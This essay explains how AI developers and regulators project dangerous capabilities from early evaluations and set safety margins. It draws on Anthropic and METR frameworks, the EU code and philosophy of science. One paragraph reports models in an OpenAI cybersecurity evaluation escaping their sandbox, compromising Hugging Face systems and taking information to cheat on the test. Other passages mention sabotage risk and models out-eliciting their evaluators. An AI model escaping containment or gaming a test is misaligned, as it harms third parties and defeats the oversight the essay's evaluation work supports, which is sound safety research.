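# Projecting dangerous AI capabilities from early tests: worst-case estimates and safety margins

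## What early capability tests show and what must be projected from them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI developers run such tests during training and before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Most of the work concerns the areas listed in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous action by the model itself. Evaluators almost always watch a model work on something easier, cheaper and safer than causing the harm itself, and someone must then judge how dangerous the model is, or how dangerous its successor will be a few months later. Specialists disagree about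 how to make that judgement, particularly about whether it should lean towards the worst case.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and called for tests of both. Their list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money and run copies of other AI systems). As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous, even if it behaves well in ordinary use, when its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

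By December 2023, Google was reporting tests of this kind in *Gemini* (2023), its paper on the first Gemini models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models in five areas. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists these as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and weapons risks.

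### Forms of test, and what a threshold does

Question sets test a model's knowledge, often with automatic marking. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden string. Trials with human participants compare people who work with the model against people who have only ordinary resources such as web search. These trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, so an uplift of 5 means that people perform five times as well with the model. If people without the model score zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and her colleagues would treat that as a warning flag, because the model has made possible a task that people could not do before.

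Developers turn test results into action by setting capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. To set one, a developer must decide what makes an ability dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, defines an ability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. A threshold can also prompt action before a model reaches it. Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the company's thresholds, but the model's cyber uplift had increased enough over earlier versions that Google began testing more often and brought forward its work on safeguards.

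### Why evaluators rarely test the harmful act

The most obvious reason to project some dangerous capabilities rather than test them directly is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that to test certain skills in weapons development, evaluators might have to prompt a model to engage in it. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly run test for self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. In a similar incident, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a preliminary account relayed by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

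The Frontier Model Forum reports that testing the full extent of a weapons or cyberattack risk often raises legal as well as safety problems, and that even the most realistic simulations therefore rely on substitutes. Money and time also limit testing. Automated question sets take days, and the Forum estimates that targeted tests of a particular skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Large trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, and Vaccaro and colleagues observe that developers have newer models by then. Because a trial for every release may not be feasible, the Forum suggests running such trials periodically on representative models.

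Evaluators use a proxy task, an easier or safer task that they test in place of the harmful one. Suppose biologists believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon. Evaluators can then test whether a model can guide novices through harmless laboratory work. This inference depends on the biologists being right. If the main obstacle is something else, a model can fail the proxy task and still help an attacker.

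### Zero out of twenty

A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty about a model's capability remains after a run of failures. An evaluator gives a model one attempt at each of sixty agent tasks, divided into three tiers of difficulty. The evaluator is worried about an attack that would require at least the skill needed for the hard tier.

| Tier | Solved | Observed rate | True rates still open at 95% confidence |
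|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Medium | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| Hard | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 14% |

(The ranges are two-sided for the easy and medium tiers and one-sided for the hard tier, where only the upper end is in question.)

The 14% is the true success rate on hard tasks at which the model would have a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. At any higher rate, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, here 15%. The figure falls slowly with further testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 trials without an event to support a claim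 that the rate is below 1%.

This 14% is an *upper bound*, a value below which someone claims the true capability lies, with stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A *best estimate* is the forecaster's central judgement, not deliberately shifted towards danger or safety. Here it might be 0%, the observed rate, though hardly anyone would believe the true rate is exactly zero. A forecaster who initially considered every rate equally likely would estimate 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The 4.5% estimate and the 14% upper bound are both reasonable readings of the same twenty failures, yet they differ by a factor of three. After 299 failures, the same method would give a best estimate of 0.3% and an upper bound of 1%, a gap of less than one percentage point.

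The eight successes on medium tasks are stronger evidence. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a lower bound. Failing a task does not prove that the model is unable to do it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

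The 14% applies only to the model's average success rate on tasks like these twenty, with the prompts, tools, computing budget and marking scheme that this evaluator used. Kaur stresses that a measured rate depends on the whole test setup and will change if the evaluator changes the procedure or the scoring, even if the model stays the same. An average can also hide high success rates on individual tasks. If the model fails its only attempt at a task, its success rate on that task could still be anywhere below 95%, and an attacker may need only one such task to work.

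The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If one broken tool spoiled all 20 attempts, the evaluator has in effect a single observation. Developers' published figures often do not fit the textbook case either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines a selection of reported zero and near-zero results. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the complexity of the challenge. An evaluator cannot put these figures directly into the formula above, and a "0%" reported without a count supports no bound.

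Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, recommends asking of any trial that found no side effects how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The formula accounts for the number of patients but not for the thoroughness of the methods.

### Five projections from one result

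Making a decision about the model from its average rate on these tasks in this set-up requires five separate projections, which may all have to be based on one early result.

One projection runs *from easy tasks to hard ones*. In Google's 2023 tests, the strongest Gemini models solved various entry-level hacking challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to span a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could watch a capability approach the danger level. Difficulty is commonly measured by how long a task takes a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Projecting within one level of difficulty is easy. A model that answers 60% of a question set correctly should do about as well on further questions from the same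 set, as Barnett and Thiergart say, but real tasks are not drawn from that set.

Evaluators must also project *from their own use of the model to the best possible use*. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability evaluators drew out and the model's full ability. This gap can go unnoticed. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did markedly better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that even minor changes to an agent's prompts, supporting software or computing budget can improve its performance enough to reverse a reported result.

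The projection *from few attempts to many* is partly arithmetic. In the invented example, the model had one try at each task, but an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying. At a true success rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An average score doesn't show what the best of many attempts can achieve. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research tasks, the model's average performance fell below the human baseline, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions human experts had written.

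Evaluators must also project from today's model to those of the coming months, which they cannot test because they do not exist yet. Many developers' plans rely on a precursor capability, which they assume will appear before the dangerous one and so give warning of it. A trend-break, a jump in capability not predicted by the past rate of progress, could remove that warning. Developers face the same difficulty within a single training run, because they often test an unfinished version and then keep training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, methods for checking how much the finished model differs from the tested version are not yet reliable, so developers estimate the change conservatively.

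The last step is *from the test to the world*. Researchers call this external validity, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines as the extent to which results can stand in for a model's behaviour outside the evaluation. Two biology studies that CSIS reports show how a written test alone could lead readers to expect a larger effect than researchers find in a laboratory. In the written study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

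Of these projections, better elicitation, more attempts and later models raise the estimate above the measured score, while harder tasks lower it. Moving from a trial to real-world conditions can do either. Trial organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone, but a real attacker may also find an approach that no evaluator thought to test. Readers therefore cannot judge whether a raw score is cautious or alarming until they know which projections apply and how large each is.

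### Misses and false alarms

If the developer in the example of the twenty hard tasks had set its threshold at a 10% success rate, the best estimate of 4.5% would fall below the threshold and the upper bound of 14% would lie above it. A developer who acted on the best estimate would release the model and risk a miss (treating a dangerous model as safe). One who acted on the upper bound would hold the model back or add safeguards, and risk a false alarm (treating a safe model as dangerous). The safety margin is the gap a developer deliberately leaves between a measured result and the level it treats as dangerous.

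Vaccaro and colleagues regard missing a dangerous capability as a worse error than a false alarm, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may for the same reason send more models for further testing than need it. Neither quantifies how much worse a miss is, although the right safety margin depends on it.

More testing would resolve some of the disagreement in this example. If the model failed nine more times, for 29 failures in all, the upper bound would fall to just under 10%, and the two developers could then agree about the average success rate on these tasks in this set-up. Nine more runs of the same test would not help them agree about what a better-equipped user would get from the model, or what next spring's model will do.

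## The case for adding a pessimistic margin

The developer that held back its model because the upper bound was 14% was allowing only for the chance that twenty attempts had understated the model's success rate. People who favour a pessimistic margin want developers to allow for other risks too. They treat a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since it reflects what one team got the model to do in a limited time. Models also improve between tests, and a developer that discovers a danger may need months to build safeguards against it. They conclude that a developer should act while the measured result is still some way below the level it considers dangerous.

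Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that evaluators lack good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do. She could not rule out that someone would find a technique that made GPT-4, or a model only slightly better, far more capable than anyone had realised. It would reassure her more to find a skill that the dangerous task clearly requires and that the model cannot learn even from direct training, such as recognising when to abandon a failing strategy. In most cases, though, she expected a model trained on a reasonably large set of examples to do about as well as people. OpenAI similarly treats a one-time elicitation effort in its own tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

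When Barnes's team evaluated GPT-4 before its release, they forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of the model than they had. The public found fewer ways than the team expected. Barnes had seen fairly large gains, but these came from OpenAI's continued training of the model, and no single prompting trick had transformed it. This experience with one model supports a margin for steady improvement better than it supports a margin for sudden leaps.

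### How early a developer would have to act

The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve and how long a developer takes to notice and respond. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, includes a danger line for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, offensive tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose that a developer adopts this line and tests every six months. Its models' time horizon doubles every four months, and it needs three months to build safeguards. Suppose also that skilled users can get the model to complete tasks 1.5 times as long as those it completed for the evaluators. The developer must then act when the measured time horizon reaches

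A = D / (e × 2^((r + b)/d))

where D is the danger line, e the elicitation factor of 1.5, r the time between tests, b the time needed to build safeguards, and d the doubling time. The table adds these allowances one at a time.

| What the developer allows for | Measured time horizon at which it must act |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 hours |
| Six months of growth until the next test | 2 hours 50 minutes |
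| Also three months to build safeguards | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Also users who get 1.5 times as much from the model | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Also a doubling time of three months instead of four | 40 minutes |

Most of the difference between eight hours and 40 minutes comes from ordinary forecasting. A forecaster using only best estimates would still allow for nine months of growth and for an elicitation gap. Only the last row is pessimistic, because there the developer plans for faster progress than its best estimate. People can therefore agree that developers should act well before the danger line and still disagree about whether to add a pessimistic margin.

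Barnes described two ways to set such a margin. A developer can define the danger line and work down from it, as in the table. Or it can build the hardest test that it is confident a model will pass before becoming dangerous, and act when a model passes. As evaluators get better at building hard tests and estimating the remaining distance, they can move the signal to act closer to the danger line, making the rule less over-cautious. She also suggested testing the model with help, such as hints, a task already broken into steps, or a very large computing budget. The developer would act when the model succeeds with help, and the margin would be the time until it succeeds alone.

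Working down from the danger line requires a scale on which progress is predictable and a step near the bottom means the same as a step near the top. The calculation above, for example, assumes that progress from one hour to two takes as long as progress from four to eight. The scale must also track the danger itself. Scores on a multiple-choice test can follow a smooth trend even when researchers don't know what any score implies about harm. Barnes thought the lack of a good scale was the biggest bottleneck.

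Barnes also separated two decisions that need different margins. Before a large training run, a developer wants to know how far it can safely scale up. Once the model exists, the developer needs to allow for what people will learn to do with it. She thought a test could be useful even if it raised the alarm only after a model became dangerous, as long as it did so soon, because the worst consequences do not all follow at once.

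### Margins in company rules

Anthropic wrote numerical margins into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it adopted in September 2023. The company was to test its models every three months and use a sixfold "scaling buffer". A model that passed the tests should remain below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In an illustration from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), developers triple both computing power and algorithmic efficiency in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five.

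Anthropic had trouble keeping to these numbers. In October 2024, it disclosed in its public log of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said it could not predict buffers with confidence using its current techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic was assessing its own compliance, and the sixfold figure had made the buffer look more precise to outsiders than it was.

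According to the same entry, Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late and was extending the interval from three months to six so that its staff would not rush elicitation. At a four-month doubling time, three more months of growth multiply the time horizon by about 1.7. A more thorough test makes up for the delay only if it raises the measured time horizon by at least that factor compared with a rushed test.

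Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3 of its policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy also included a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if others do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2026 it clarified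 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

Version 3 kept capability thresholds and the existing safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In its industry recommendations, it calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed multiple would leave out, but it is also easier to adjust when a result is inconvenient, so it matters a great deal who reviews it. Anthropic says it aims to have independent outside experts review its risk reports.

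Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level that it considers dangerous. A model that passes the alert threshold has not reached the dangerous level, but Google thinks a successor could before the next round of tests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google responded by testing more often and working on safeguards earlier, without having to conclude that the model was dangerous. A false alarm at this stage would have led to some extra testing and early engineering work.

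METR uses the same approach in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders. A developer starts with question sets that take few resources to run and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. On a test of understanding laboratory protocols, METR lists 38.4% for the average expert and 20% for GPT-4o, one of those models, so a threshold well below both would be less than about half the expert score. METR leaves the exact number to each developer.

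If a model crosses any of these thresholds, the developer runs fuller tests and repeats them whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. (With a sixfold buffer, testing at each fourfold increase would leave a 1.5-fold margin.) Before scaling up further, the developer must argue in writing that the next model will not pass a dangerous level for which the developer lacks safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

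For each danger, METR also asks developers to publish an early-warning score, below which they are confident that the model is not dangerous, and their best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The gap between the two is the safety margin, so publishing both would let outsiders see how much caution a developer has added to its forecast. METR offers the template as an example and warns that its later stages may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models.

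### The margin in the EU code

European officials have also adopted the idea. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. In its published Q&A, the Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

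In recital (g) of the chapter, companies that sign the code recognise that the precautionary principle is important, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. They also recognise that, when identifying risks, they should extrapolate from how quickly people are adopting AI models and how research and development is progressing. The recital supports looking ahead when a company decides which risks to study. It contains no instruction to assume the worst about how large each risk is, and under recital (c) measures should be proportionate to the risk.

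Measure 1.1 requires a company to estimate, for each risk it has divided into tiers, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also use forecasts made with other companies. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

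These forecasts don't have to be pessimistic. In METR's 2025 example framework, which draws mainly on the code, developers fill in dates for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecast. A company that plans to have its safeguards ready by the 10th-percentile date accepts a one-in-ten chance, by its own estimate, that the capability will arrive first. Another company with the same forecast accepts a one-in-two chance if it plans for the 50th-percentile date.

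Measure 4.1 introduces the safety margin. A company must include one when it decides whether each risk from a model, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and it must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the source of the risk, for example because capabilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
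- the safeguards, which people may circumvent or switch off.

The formula given earlier accounts for growth and elicitation but not for safeguards failing after the developer has built them. Measure 4.1 requires companies to allow for such failures too. It also refers to past accuracy, which ties the margin to a company's record. A company whose earlier assessments proved too optimistic has reason to widen its margin, and one with a good record could reasonably argue for a narrower one.

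The European Commission's text gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one. Instead, Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. Measure 4.2 also requires it to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so waiting until that happens would breach the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. Officials have therefore had little time to challenge the margins that companies choose.

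### Safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

Some developers have gone further and reversed the burden of proof, adding safeguards unless they can show that the model is not dangerous. METR includes this rule in its template for developers behind the leaders. A developer must apply the safeguards for a dangerous capability unless it has reasonably strong evidence, after allowing for a safety margin, that its model lacks that capability. If necessary, it must stop development and deployment until the safeguards are ready. Before claiming such evidence, it must try to get the model to succeed using the methods that a malicious user with the full model might use, including further training on harmful tasks. In the example of the twenty failed tasks, the developer would act on the upper bound.

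Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could give seriously dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). As Anthropic now describes them, these include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft of the model. Earlier that month, the company had narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, so the precautionary decision did not require it to defend against them.

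In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, "High" for biological risk and applied the safeguards that go with that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. METR groups Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with these cases. In all three, the developer decided that its model *may* have reached the company's threshold for biological risk and introduced matching safety and security measures.

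METR's example framework builds on these decisions. A developer presumes that its own model is dangerous if it scores about as well as those three models on biological proxy tests, until better evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift, overturns that presumption. This gives smaller developers a usable threshold without paying for a large trial. However, if the first three decisions were false alarms, developers that follow the framework will repeat them.

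Later evidence has not settled whether the safeguards were needed. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes is the kind of study METR had in mind, and it found no significant effect, which makes it more likely that the alarm was false. But a trial can miss a real effect, and the written study that CSIS also reports is evidence that the alarm was justified. The trial also cannot show what newer models can do. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not withdrawn the safeguards, and its policy still committed it to maintaining or improving them.

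A similar problem arises with models that might take over AI research. Barnes treats this ability partly as a question of margins, since a model that greatly accelerated AI research could bring every other danger closer. She also points out that evaluations offer little safety once a model can put more effort into drawing out its own abilities than the evaluators did. Under the policy in force in February 2026, Anthropic had to make a detailed case about the risk of misaligned behaviour once a model passed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for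 Opus 4.6.

This precaution was less burdensome than the biological ones, because Anthropic had to write a report but not restrict the model's users. Under the company's later policy, the threshold for sabotage applies as soon as it is *plausible* that AI systems could make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic's recommendations then allow developers to rely on a fairly simple argument about what their systems cannot do. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects them to add evidence from monitoring, internal restrictions and tests of how the systems tend to behave.

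## The case for best estimates without built-in pessimism

People who oppose a pessimistic margin object to building caution into the estimate itself. In their view, an evaluator who believes a model succeeds on 4.5% of hard tasks should report 4.5% and say how unsure she is, so that whoever decides about the release can be as careful as the stakes require. If she reports 14% to be safe, her readers cannot tell how much of the number comes from the twenty tests and how much from caution.

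After those twenty failures, a forecaster who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put the chance that the true rate is above x at (1 − x)^21. That gives an 11% chance that the model exceeds the developer's 10% threshold, and just under a 1% chance that it exceeds 20%. Two companies can use this same estimate and make different decisions, since one that can shut its service down within the hour might accept those odds, while one about to publish the model for anyone to download, which it can never take back, might refuse them.

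### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Philosophers of science argued about this division of labour in the 1950s. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

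The 14% upper bound depends on a judgement of this kind, the choice of 95% confidence. At 80% confidence the same twenty failures give a bound of 8%, which is under the developer's threshold, and at 99% they give 21%. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that tests show is probably free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, makes both decisions at once and gets one wrong. Applying the strictest standard to everyone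 would be wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both the same probability and let each decide, or else to judge each use separately.

Dangerous capability evaluations also have more than one user. A smaller developer that follows METR's example framework starts from precautionary decisions that three larger developers made about biological risk. Those companies made the decisions for their own products, with their own safeguards and customers, and the smaller developer's stakes may be different.

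Jeffrey also considered a formal rule for pessimists, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which selects the option whose worst risk is smallest. Wald compared this to playing a game against Nature, with Nature trying to maximise the player's losses. Jeffrey thought it odd to suppose that Nature cares about human likes and dislikes, and he rejected minimax as a general rule. But he conceded that people sometimes do well to act with maximum caution, and that nobody had a good account of when. Defenders of a margin can point out that AI misuse involves a real opponent, since an attacker will look for the tasks on which the model helps most. That is a good reason to estimate the model's performance on those tasks, but a weaker reason to inflate the estimate, because the attacker chooses how to use the model and doesn't control what it can do.

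Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4.5%, and so has decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and possibly a fatal one, but he thought it did not save Rudner's view.

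Heather Douglas later gave a concrete example of the objection in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Anyone classifying a doubtful slide risks missing a cancer or reporting a false one. Too many missed cancers lead to weak regulation, and too many false ones lead to needless regulation. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh these consequences while still producing the data, well before anyone calculates a probability. If they try to avoid this by attaching an error estimate to each classification, they must still judge whether the estimate is good enough.

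AI evaluators also have to decide how to count ambiguous results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the coding model, released in November 2025, scored 77% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the experts' consensus score of 80%. If evaluators count the questions it refused to answer as successes, because it might have known the answers, the model scores above the experts.

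OpenAI disclosed the effect of both choices, which is the most that Jeffrey's side can ask for. Douglas shows that evaluators cannot report a probability free of value judgements, but this doesn't mean they should add a further pessimistic adjustment at the end. She complains that judgements buried deep in a calculation are hard to discuss openly, and an undisclosed margin would add another such judgement.

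Defenders of the margin have a more practical reply, which is that Jeffrey imagined a scientist advising a separate doctor and vet, whereas an AI developer tests its own model, interprets the results and earns money from the release. It can interpret a wide probability distribution in its own favour, and a margin fixed in advance makes this harder. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion, arguing that scientists who advise governments cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements. The division of labour therefore works best when the evaluators are independent and the people who receive the probabilities have to explain how they used them.

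### Margins that experience cannot correct

A second objection is that a margin with no measured basis can be badly wrong for years without anyone finding out. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describe this problem most clearly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), though they were writing about estimates of human extinction, a much more speculative subject than a model's hacking skills. They argue that a forecaster could justify such an estimate with records of similar past events or a reliable theory, but that neither exists for extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

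A good track record does not show that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Their forecasts differ only for the rarest events, where the difference barely affects their scores. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the accurate forecaster score better. Underestimates, however, can ruin a forecaster's score. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the high end of her range, and her scores will hardly ever show that she is overestimating.

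How far this objection applies to capability tests depends on how the margin was set. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks, because these events are common enough to build a track record. A forecast that models will reach an eight-hour time horizon by March can be checked in March. An evaluator can also check an allowance for elicitation against what the public later gets out of the model, as Barnes's team did with GPT-4. Margins based on errors measured in these ways survive the objection, and the EU code seems to favor them, since it refers to the past accuracy of similar assessments. The objection is much stronger against an extra factor added for unknown dangers, because no result could show that the factor was too large.

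A reader commenting under the essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They answer that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, so whoever proposes the limits must justify the numbers. Defenders of a margin put the burden of proof on the developer, who is exposing other people to danger. More data will not resolve that disagreement. The disagreement matters less for voluntary company rules, because Narayanan and Kapoor question only the use of forecasts in public policy and say that forecasts may well help private decision-makers.

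Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. According to a summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to prepare society to withstand misuse. They also warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

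Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which answers a writer who thought AI's cyber and biological risks justified restricting what companies can release. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, lists its three objections to such interventions: they restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, they limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of governance. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience instead. If hospitals and power companies can withstand attacks, less depends on whether an evaluator's estimate was right. But the essay also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, and a defender of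 safety margins can reply that developers need them until that changes.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

A pessimistic margin produces more false alarms, and people who have sat through many false alarms may ignore the next one. A small drop in attention can cancel the margin's benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new models are dangerous. With a narrow margin, a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so about one alarm in three is real. With a wide margin, it flags 98% of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. If developers respond to the wide margin's alarms 9% less often than they would to the narrow margin's, they stop fewer dangerous models, even though the test flags more of them.

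We can only guess how quickly companies and governments would tire of alarms, and some institutions do not seem to tire of them. Douglas notes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing a heart attack. However, doctors can usually find out within hours whether an alarm was real, while the biological alarms that three AI developers raised in 2025 remain unresolved. Defenders of the developers' decisions can add that a safeguard that prevented an attack would look, from outside, just like a response to a false alarm.

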